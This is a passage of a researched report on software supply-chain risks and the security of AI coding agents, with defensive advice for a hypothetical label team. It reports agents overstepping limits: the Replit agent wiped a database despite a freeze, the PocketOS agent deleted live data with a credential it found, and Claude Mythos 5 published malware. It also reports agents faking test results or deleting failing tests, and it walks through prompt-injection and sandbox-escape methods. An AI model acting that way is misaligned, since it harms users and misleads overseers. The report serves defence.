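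Changing the model helps more, but it can make the model worse at coding. Spracklen and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model further on 560,000 answers from their earlier tests, having filtered out those with false names. This lowered its rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking names while the model is writing them, which avoids retraining. If the check relies on a list of registered packages, it has the same weakness as looking a name up by hand, because the list will include malware that nobody has reported yet.

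### Real packages in vulnerable versions

An agent may choose the right package and still install an old version with a known flaw. Its training data contains years of tutorials and projects that name the versions current when they were written, and security researchers have since found flaws in many of those versions.

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, compared agents with people using 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a publicly known vulnerability at the time.

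| Measure | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen versions with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Vulnerable choices for which a fixed version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Vulnerabilities fixed minus vulnerabilities introduced | −98 | +1,316 |

A major upgrade may break code written for the old version, so the agents' bad choices were also harder to repair. However, 23.3% of the vulnerabilities that humans introduced were critical, the highest severity, compared with 12.0% for agents.

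These figures don't show that an agent would do worse than a person on the same job, because Singla and colleagues could not match the tasks. The human pull requests also contained about six times as many dependency changes each. Some of them may have been deliberate clean-ups, which would explain much of the difference in vulnerabilities fixed. A known vulnerability may also be harmless in a product that never uses the faulty part of the package.

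The gap in the first row is also small compared with the risk both groups share. If a product has 40 dependencies and each choice is independent, the chance that at least one has a known vulnerability is about 63% at the agents' rate and 48% at the humans'. Either way, the team needs an automatic check, which is easy to build because a safe version was usually available.

Agents do not seem to add packages carelessly. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency, and 75% of those specified a version. However, Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions by agents in data from the same collection. A few pull requests that set up whole projects could account for many of these, and the two studies may also define an addition differently. If new packages are as rare as Twist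 and Zhang found, a team can realistically have a person examine each one. That person would face far fewer requests than the testers who approved dangerous commands out of habit.

### Working code that is not secure

The agent may also write most of the label application's own code, and the usual check is whether that code works. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested how well this check protects against security flaws. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. They varied the amount of code to rewrite from a single function to many files, which made 450 tasks. The descriptions never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack still succeeded against it.

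The best of the six models, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of the tasks. The other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. The researchers repeated the test on four models, adding a sentence to each task that asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
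| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

A one-sentence reminder takes very little effort for this much improvement, so every team should include one. Even with the reminder, more than half of the results were broken or insecure.

In one failure, Kimi-K3 wrote a feature for importing data files, tested it with 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. The feature passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests. The model had used a standard file reader in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file create program objects of the sender's choosing. An attacker can often use this to run code. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the reader's safe mode.

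Agents did best at avoiding flaws that careful programming prevents anyway, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts on these memory-safety tasks produced code that was working and secure. The figure fell to 2.4% where the code had to refuse to fetch certain web addresses. It was 0.7% where the code had to withhold information from people who shouldn't see it, and a model can't determine who those people are without being given that information. Results on these last two kinds of task remained among the lowest even with the reminder.

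The label team might ask for a page where suppliers can view and correct their records. An agent could build a working page that still lets one supplier open a competitor's recipes by changing a number in the web address. The team should state in the request that suppliers may see only their own records, and add a test that tries to break this rule. Wu and colleagues tested only a general reminder, but a specific rule gives the agent information it lacked.

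A second model may also catch some flaws that the first one misses, because different models failed on different tasks. In 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models wrote code that worked and was secure, well above the best score for any single model. But when security experts examined 20 failures from each model, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. A reviewing model trained on the same public code could miss the same flaw.

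The benchmark probably makes everyday coding look more dangerous than it is. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, and some of Claude Fable 5's attempts failed because Anthropic's safety system rejected them. Every task came from a mistake that human developers had already made, and the study gives no human score for comparison. Both leading models now have successors. *DualGauge* (2025) nevertheless found similar weaknesses using a different set of tasks. Its strongest model wrote code that was both correct and secure for fewer than 15% of the tasks in each language, and tools and repeated attempts did not reliably help.

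Evidence from real projects is more favourable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared vulnerabilities in agents' and humans' pull requests, and found no type significantly more common in the agents' work. Passwords and keys written directly into the code were rarer, appearing in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones, as was code that runs text as a program, at 0.2% and 0.8%. These results are compatible with the benchmarks because every benchmark task is built around a serious flaw, while most everyday changes give a programmer little opportunity to create one. A missing rule about who may see a record is also harder to find in a pull request than a password.

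### Package controls and what each one misses

Companies have several controls for packages, most of them older than coding agents. Each works against some failures and does nothing about others.

| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Records the exact version and checksum of every package, so that later installations get identical files | A package that was already malicious or vulnerable when the team first installed it |
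| Approved registry | Allows installation only from a company's own list of checked packages | A mistake by whoever checked the package, or a flaw that appears later |
| Waiting period | Rejects releases younger than, for example, seven days | Malware that stays undetected for longer than that |
| Blocking install scripts | Stops a package from running code during installation | Malware that runs when the application first uses the package |
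| Vulnerability scan | Compares installed versions with a database of known flaws | Flaws that nobody has reported, including those in the team's own code |
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | Lists every component in a release | Whether any of those components is safe |
| Signed build | Shows who built a file and, in stricter schemes, from which source code | Malware that its author put in the source and signed |

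Vulnerability scans are the easiest control for teams to overrate. If an attacker registered a package an hour ago, the vulnerability database has no entry for it and the scan reports no problem. The databases also have a backlog. 張 reports that NIST, the American standards agency that maintains the main database, admitted in April 2026 that it could not keep up with analysing new vulnerability reports, which had increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

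A waiting period covers part of this gap, because it gives security companies time to examine a new package before the team installs it. Patient attackers can respond by making their malware harder to notice. 張 describes another North Korean operation that published clean versions first, to build trust, and added the malware in later updates. One of its packages had more than 10,000 downloads before anyone flagged it. The team should apply the waiting period to every update as well as new packages, but allow exceptions for urgent security fixes, because delaying those would leave a known vulnerability open for a week.

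Blocking install scripts removes the quickest route onto a developer's machine, but attackers have adapted. The packages in Loupia's article ran their code as soon as a program imported them, so they needed no install script. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes another package that did the same, after recording millions of downloads. A high download count is therefore weak evidence that a package is safe.

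How reliable a package's signature is depends on the system that issues it. npm's Trusted Publishing lets a package's owner name an automated build from which the registry will accept releases, which avoids long-lived passwords that could be stolen. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom found a flaw in this system that exposed more than 1,500 packages.

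If a package turns out to be malicious, a company with good SBOMs can find the affected releases in minutes, though SBOMs don't keep malicious packages out by themselves. An SBOM should also show which packages an agent chose, since nobody may remember deciding to use them. According to 張, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends extending these records to agents and treating an agent's installation of a package as a privileged operation.

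A registry of approved packages would suit the label team best, because its application does a narrow job and seldom needs new ones. The agent could propose a package but not install it, and a developer would see the package's age, maintainers and dependencies before adding it to the approved list. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and say they need constant upkeep, which is a bigger problem for a company with hundreds of projects. The agent would also need an isolated machine for its experiments, since an attacker who hijacks the agent may try to bypass the list. A lockfile should fix the approved versions, and a person should review any change to it, because an agent that can edit the lockfile can add a bad package during ordinary work.

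### AI that makes dependencies safer

AI is also improving the packages that products already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. It used to take years of expert work, so hardly any ordinary software had it.

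The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so Claude had to prove that no input below a certain size could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof checker called Rocq then verified every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

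According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 places where a test feeds data into a library, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. A product that uses other parts of a library, or runs it on a different processor, gets weaker assurance. The proofs concern crashes and memory errors, which are close to the flaws Wu and colleagues found agents best at avoiding. The proofs do not show that a program keeps private records from unauthorized people.

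Proofs can show more than that code won't crash. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that its handshake keeps secrets and authenticates the people talking. Their 6.5 million lines of checked proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that writing such specifications is now the bottleneck, because a proof establishes only what its specification states. For the label application, someone would still have to write down what a correct label is and who may change it.

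These projects are strong evidence that AI can make established libraries safer, and many products could benefit without using a coding agent. They don't help a team choose a package, because an attacker's package has no such proof and installers don't check for one. The fixes also reach a product only after the library's maintainers release them and the product's team updates. If the label team's agent picks an old version of libexpat from memory, the application will still have the bug that Claude found.

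## Attacks on coding agents and mistakes they make with real access

A coding agent can do damage long before its code reaches customers, because it usually has access to its developer's files, permission to run commands, and the developer's credentials (passwords and the secret codes that programs use in place of them). It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as bug reports and the documentation for other people's software, so an attacker who can't break into a developer's computer may still be able to write something that the developer's agent will read.

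In these attacks the user is the victim. Checks on what the user types don't help, because the developer's request is honest and the login is genuine. The trust boundary that matters is between the agent and the text it reads. A team used to chatbot safety may put its checks in the wrong place, because much of that work deals with users who try to make the model misbehave. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a hijacked agent has the same reach as a developer's hijacked workstation.

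### What a coding agent reads and trusts

| What the agent reads | Who can write it | Why it is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md | Anyone whose change the project accepts, and the agent itself | They steer every later session |
| Issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | The developer often asks the agent to do what the text says |
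| Documentation, error messages and web pages | The authors of every package and page the agent consults | Honest ones also contain commands to run |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool's server | The owner can change them after the developer has approved the tool |
| Plugins and skills | Whoever controls their repositories | They add code or instructions that run with the developer's permissions |

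Skills are bundles of written instructions and scripts that prepare an agent for a particular job. Red Hat (2026) notes that a skill's text becomes part of the model's instructions, and that no automated defence covers this. Tools often run on a third party's server, which the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The server's owner can change what a tool returns without touching the team's code, so the team's reviewers don't see the change.

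TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* gives the example of a tool that adds details to invoices. Its name and summary stay the same, but its full description now includes an instruction for a finance agent to send along data on unpaid invoices. The person using the agent may see the task finish normally.

Attackers can put instructions for a coding agent in an error report. In *Coding Agent Security*, Huang describes a technique from June 2026 in which one fake report, passed on by the error-tracking service Sentry, could make Claude Code, Cursor or Codex run an attacker's code. The label team could face a similar attack through its own product. If a supplier's handling note crashes the application, the error log may quote the note, and a developer may ask the coding agent to investigate. The agent, which is more powerful than the label model,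 would then read text that the team had kept away from that model.

Criminals already publish malicious add-ons for coding tools. JetBrains, which makes programming software, disabled AI plugins that worked as advertised but stole the keys developers entered for their AI accounts. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an extension that posed as Claude Code and gave attackers lasting access to the developer's machine.

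Hostile skills seem to be a small minority. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. A study by the security company Snyk found critical problems in 13.4% of the skills it examined, but that figure includes carelessness such as exposed passwords. However, developers don't choose skills at random, and one group that imitated known brands was behind more than half of the confirmed malicious skills.

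### How an issue title led to a malicious release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of it, probably after hijacking another agent that Cline's own developers used. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and the security researcher who found the flaw, Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describe how the attack could work:

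1. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent running Claude to answer new issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could set it off by opening an issue, and it could run commands.
2. The software copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt. A stranger could write a title that told the agent to install a package, and the package's install script would then run the stranger's code. This worked every time Khan tried it on a copy of the project.
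3. The agent could read Cline's code but had no permission to change it. However, it shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The stranger's code could replace files in that cache.
4. The nightly job loaded the replaced files and ran them. It held Cline's publishing credentials, which the stranger could now copy.
5. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases, so the stranger could publish an official version of Cline.

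Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. After Khan published the details on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm credential, and the management page it checked did not show the one that still worked. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

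On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish version 2.3.0, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' machines. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the credential, but strong circumstantial evidence points to the issue title. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that an account called "glthub-actions", a name nearly identical to that of GitHub's own automation, opened an issue containing an injection on 28 January and then changed the title to "user error". Khan also found signs of cache tampering between 31 January and 3 February.

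Cline rates the harm as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nothing else in the package had changed. Users were lucky, since the attacker could have used the same credential to distribute malware.

A list of the agent's permissions would have looked fairly safe, apart from its ability to run commands. A data flow diagram would have been more useful, because it would have shown the cache as a data store that the release job trusted even though a process open to strangers could write to it. Cline's developers now keep caches away from any job that holds publishing credentials.

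Larger companies made similar mistakes. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that researchers ran their own code and stole credentials through coding agents in the GitHub repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies shipped similar default settings to customers, who could have the same weakness without changing any settings.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Plugin marketplaces protect users by pinning each plugin to a reviewed version. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one snapshot of the plugin's source. In theory, an attacker who later takes over the plugin can't change what users receive.

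*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, showed that this protection failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it.

The attack starts with a harmless plugin that has passed review. An attacker who controls its repository adds different code under a label that imitates the approved version's hash. Git, the software that stores and fetches the plugin's versions, can then deliver the labelled code instead of the approved version. The agent installs that code and reports that it has installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically, so the attack could reach a developer who had installed the plugin months earlier without any action on their part.

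Constantin (2026) writes in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix takes one line of code. The agent has to compare the snapshot it received with the pin and stop if they differ. Package installers have long made a similar check using the checksums in a lockfile.

AIR reported the flaw in June. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by the time Constantin wrote about it on 21 September, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the tool. AIR says a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, so developers have to update the agent itself.

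The attacker still needs control of a plugin's repository, but AIR's earlier research suggests that this isn't a big obstacle. AIR reported that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, could be taken over through the repositories behind them. AIR sells a vetted marketplace, so it benefits if open ones look dangerous. But the flaw itself isn't in much doubt, because two of the affected companies fixed it.

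### Asking an agent whether code is safe

Asking a coding agent to inspect an unfamiliar package before using it can expose a developer to attack. In an attack called "Friendly Fire", Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute planted instructions in the kind of outside code that a developer might want checked. When a user asked an agent from Anthropic or OpenAI to assess the code's security, the agent followed the instructions and ran the attacker's commands on the user's machine, despite its own safeguards.

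AI Now concludes that developers can't repair the weakness within the model. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also says human approval isn't a sufficient safeguard, and the experiment with professional testers supports this.

The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. It is consistent with the test Anthropic commissioned, in which a fixed set of attacks all failed against recent Claude models. AI Now's advice makes sense for a power grid or a defence ministry, but it seems too strict for most companies. It would rule out nearly all current coding agents, and a team can greatly reduce the harm by running the inspection on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network access.

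Even on a disposable machine, the planted text might persuade the agent to report that a malicious package is harmless. The label team could use an agent to look for problems in a package, but should not treat a clean report as approval.

Asking an agent to review a colleague's work carries a similar risk. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) reported a flaw involving Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects. An attacker could hide instructions in a pull request that made a reviewer's agent fetch sensitive data. The agent would use the reviewer's permissions, which may be much wider than the attacker's. Defra, Britain's environment department, lists hidden instructions and full user permissions as risks in its guidance, *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*. Administrators can limit the MCP server to certain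 areas, such as code or work items, which reduces what a hijacked agent can fetch.

### Damage without an attacker

Coding agents have also destroyed data when nobody was attacking them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent ran commands that wiped records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from the live database, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. It also produced false test results and wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

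The agent could do this because it had write access to the live database while it was developing the application. The freeze was an instruction that no software enforced. Replit's chief executive promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improve the tools for undoing changes, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

An accident at the company PocketOS in April 2026 began with a credential that didn't work. According to Huang, who draws on the founder Jer Crane's account, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit the problem during a routine job in a test environment. It searched the code, found another credential in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have stepped in.

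Several things had to go wrong at once: the credential was in a file the agent could read, it allowed deletion of live data, and the backups were in the same place as the database. The agent later wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". That may be right, but an explanation a model writes after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. The agent's access is much easier to establish and to change.

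Tests of hacking ability have also led to accidents. Trent summarises one that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was working in a fictional environment that should have had no connection to the internet. Its setup instructions named a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote the package, included code to steal credentials, got past PyPI's email and phone checks, and published it. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and credentials stolen from it gave access to further systems.

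The model's reasoning included the point that publishing real malware would be wrong, but the model went ahead because it mistook the real internet for part of the simulation. Willison describes a related case, which Google confirmed in October 2026, in which Gemini broke into three companies during a test conducted by the company Irregular, in one case by guessing passwords. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Because the models had been told to hack, these cases are poor evidence of how often an agent would do such things during ordinary programming. They do show that the testers failed to keep their agents off the internet, even though they had strong reason to be careful.

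### Sandboxes and what the agent leaves behind

OWASP advises running coding agents in a sandbox, such as a container or a virtual machine, with outgoing network traffic blocked unless the task needs it. Codex, for example, has network access during setup but not once the agent starts work. A good sandbox would have contained most of the damage from Friendly Fire, because the attacker's commands would have run on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

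An agent's work eventually has to leave the sandbox, and many sandboxes have failed at that point. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports attacks, described by the security company Pillar, in which trusted software outside the sandbox reads what the agent has written inside it. An agent may have permission to write only in the project folder, but the developer's editor and build tools also open that folder and treat some files as settings or commands. A hijacked agent can stay inside the sandbox and leave a harmful file in the folder, which one of these tools then runs with the developer's full permissions.

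Other flaws let agents or files bypass the protections more directly. The table draws on Huang and three news reports: ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) and Zorz's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

| Weak point | What went wrong | Vendors' response |
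|---|---|---|
| Links between files ("GhostApproval") | A malicious repository could lead six coding assistants to files outside the permitted folder | Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the flaw high or critical and fixed it |
| Git settings | Eight flaws let a received repository run commands through seven coding agents | Four flaws remained open when The Hacker News reported them in September 2026 |
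| Built-in browsers | In VS Code and Codex, one file could read the developer's whole disk | Neither had a fix on 29 October 2026 |
| Claude Code's network limits | A setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it, and another flaw also bypassed the limits | Anthropic fixed both without a security notice |

ITPro found no evidence that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack. Even so, the list is long enough that a team should plan for its sandbox to fail. Silent fixes are also a problem for threat modelling, because a team can't tell whether it was exposed and needs to replace its credentials.

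The safest arrangement for the label team is to build and test the agent's code inside the sandbox too. Developers should take out only the source files they have reviewed, and open them in an editor that doesn't run a project's settings automatically. This is less convenient than sharing a folder with the agent, but it adds a check at the boundary that Pillar's attacks crossed.

### Credentials that expire and do little

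A sandbox gives little protection if it contains a powerful credential. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with an ordinary request to the hosting company, and a network filter might well have allowed that request. OWASP recommends credentials that cover only the current task and expire soon afterwards. Huang compares five coding tools and finds that none gives the agent a separate credential for each task. A company that sells access controls sponsored Huang's article, but the PocketOS case supports the article's argument.

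Developers also need to keep other credentials where the agent can't read them. Many list their password files in .gitignore, which tells Git what to leave out of a repository. OWASP warns that this doesn't hide the files from a coding agent, which reads the disk directly.

Cline's experience shows why credentials should expire quickly. If the thief took the npm credential by 3 February, when the suspicious failures ended, it remained usable for at least two weeks. A credential that expired within an hour would have been useless by 17 February, even though Cline had deleted the wrong credential. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm credentials, and it now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

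Short-lived credentials would not have stopped the whole attack, because an attacker who controls the release job can publish while its temporary credential is valid. Cline therefore also had to stop the job from loading files that strangers could influence.

### Separating agents and reviewing releases

An agent that reads strangers' text should not be able to publish anything. Cline concluded that its old setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. It removed the agent and plans to let any successor only read, not run commands.

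Giving the jobs to separate agents is not enough protection if one agent can instruct the other. Hyrax (2026) describes a Google project with over 90 million downloads. It used low-privilege agents for outside contributors and high-privilege agents for maintainers. Pillar showed that instructions in a pull request could make a low-privilege agent pass a prompt to a high-privilege one, which exposed credentials. Google fixed the problem but decided the finding did not qualify for a reward. Multi-CaMeL addresses the same weakness. A simpler option for sorting issues is to let the first agent choose only from fixed labels, such as "bug" or "question".

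Review before release gives people another chance to catch a hijacked or mistaken agent. OWASP warns that reviewers tend to focus on the change they asked for and miss edits elsewhere, such as a new build command or a deleted test. It recommends reading every changed file and requiring named reviewers for instruction files and anything that runs automatically during a build or release. Agents sometimes delete or weaken a failing test to make the results look good, so a person should approve changes to tests too.

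Lapses in review can affect many people. In July 2025, an attacker got a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with about 964,000 installations. The prompt instructed the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said the commands were too malformed to run in normal conditions. Some researchers replied that part of the code had run, though without causing damage.

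The attacker behind the unauthorised Cline release added an install command only to the published package, so reading the source would not have caught it. Cline now attaches to each release a signed record linking it to a particular commit and build, which makes a package published outside that process easier to spot.

The label team can apply these controls without much new software. Its coding agent can work on a disposable machine with invented supplier records and no credentials for the live record store, the shared allergen database or the printers. A separate job, which no agent can instruct, can build each release from reviewed source and hold the only publishing credential. The live records also need backups under a separate account, so that a credential left in the wrong file can't be used to delete both the records and the backups.

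## How failures spread between systems and into the physical world

The unauthorised Cline release reached about 4,000 machines because they all accepted releases from the same publishing account. Their owners could not have found the problem by reviewing their own code. An ecosystem-level failure starts in one organisation and causes damage in others. It can spread through a shared component, output that another system treats as fact, stolen credentials, or messages between agents.

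### Shared components

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It then got in through business software Anthropic had bought from other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists what the agents reached, including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

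Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but says it did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that the systems held contact details for some customers and partners. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day and kept the affected software off until its suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

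The test ran under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Anthropic says that Cathedral broke some of the rules and exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral, which sells security tools, says it minimised its access to data. Neither company has named the suppliers, so the suppliers' other customers can't tell from these reports whether they had the same flaws. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for everyone. A threat model that covered only Claude would probably have omitted the personnel software.

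A shared component can also cause failures by becoming unavailable. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* describes how GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds on 5 June 2026. One of them held functions-action, a small program that other companies' release systems fetch whenever they send new software to part of Microsoft's cloud. Without it, those releases failed. Wallen (2026) asked Microsoft what to use instead in *GitHub action `Azure/functions-action` down*. Microsoft suggested other ways to deploy and later restored access.

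TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that an attacker allegedly used credentials that had been stolen the month before and never replaced. If so, the broken releases came from the effort to contain the attack. OpenSourceMalware advises teams to pin such components to an exact commit. Pinning guards against altered code, but the component still comes from the same repository, so a team needs its own copy to keep releasing while that repository is offline.

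### Output that another system takes as fact

In a case that did not involve AI, Celia Marsh, who had a severe milk allergy, died in December 2017 after eating a wrap from the sandwich chain Pret a Manger. The coroner found that the wrap's "dairy-free" yoghurt contained milk protein from a contaminated starch. The yoghurt's maker had documents that flagged the risk but did not pass the warning on to its customers, and everyone further along the supply chain relied on the words "dairy-free".

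Software relies on other software's output in the same way. In one case from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during a test, and 15 outside systems fetched it in the ordinary course of their work. The model did not connect to any of these systems and, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, had no information that they existed. A log of the model's connections could have shown the upload but not which systems fetched the package. An analyst therefore has to list who or what reads a system's output, as well as what the system can connect to.

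For the label assistant, that list includes the printers, the retailers' websites, the shared allergen database and every company that queries it. A retailer might use the feed to offer a "sesame-free" filter, so a shopper could rely on the false entry without seeing the label. Corrections have to reach all these places, so the manufacturer should record who received each version of a label and send those recipients a withdrawal notice that their software can process.

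### Stolen credentials and package worms

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. The package worm Shai-Hulud, named after the giant sandworms in *Dune*, appeared on the npm registry in September 2025. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), it compromised over 500 packages. It works as follows:

1. A developer or an automated build system installs an infected package, and the worm runs.
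2. The worm searches the machine for credentials, including those for GitHub and for cloud services.
3. It sends what it finds to the attacker and also posts it in a public repository.
4. It logs in to npm as the developer, adds itself to other packages and publishes the infected versions.
5. Other people install these packages, and the cycle starts again on their machines.

A second version followed in November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, though the download figure measures the packages' normal popularity rather than the number of victims.

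Two companies hit by the worm have described how far it spread. It infected 17 packages belonging to Postman, which makes tools for developers, and the last of them stayed available for about six hours. Chehab writes in *Root Cause Analysis* that the worm never had access to customer data because Postman keeps its environments separate. At Trigger.dev, which makes software for running background jobs, the attack used one engineer's account to overwrite code and close pull requests across several repositories, but it did not infect any of the company's own packages.

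Miasma, a worm descended from Shai-Hulud, spread in 2026 after a criminal group publicly released Shai-Hulud's toolkit. It entered Red Hat, a large software company, on 29 May. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the entry to a developer's GitHub account, which the attacker had taken over through malware in an extension for the code editor VS Code. The attacker infected 32 packages and changed settings files so that the malware could spread to colleagues who opened the same folders. Red Hat found no infected package in any of its products.

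The infected packages had genuine signatures because the attackers published them through Red Hat's normal release process, which signed them automatically (Microsoft, 2026). The signatures correctly showed where the files came from, but any company that took them as proof of safety would have installed the worm. The worm collected credentials, including keys for Anthropic's models.

Miasma also makes cleanup risky, because it can plant a decoy credential and delete the developer's files if someone revokes that credential. A team that finds the worm should therefore disconnect the affected machine before revoking any credentials. It should still move quickly, because attackers can exploit a forgotten credential, as the Cline case showed.

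SecurityWeek describes a variant of the worm, called Hades, that spread beyond npm through Python packages on PyPI. On 24 June, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish more than 20 infected package versions in under three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026). Nobody can review or interrupt a release at that speed, so limits have to be in place beforehand.

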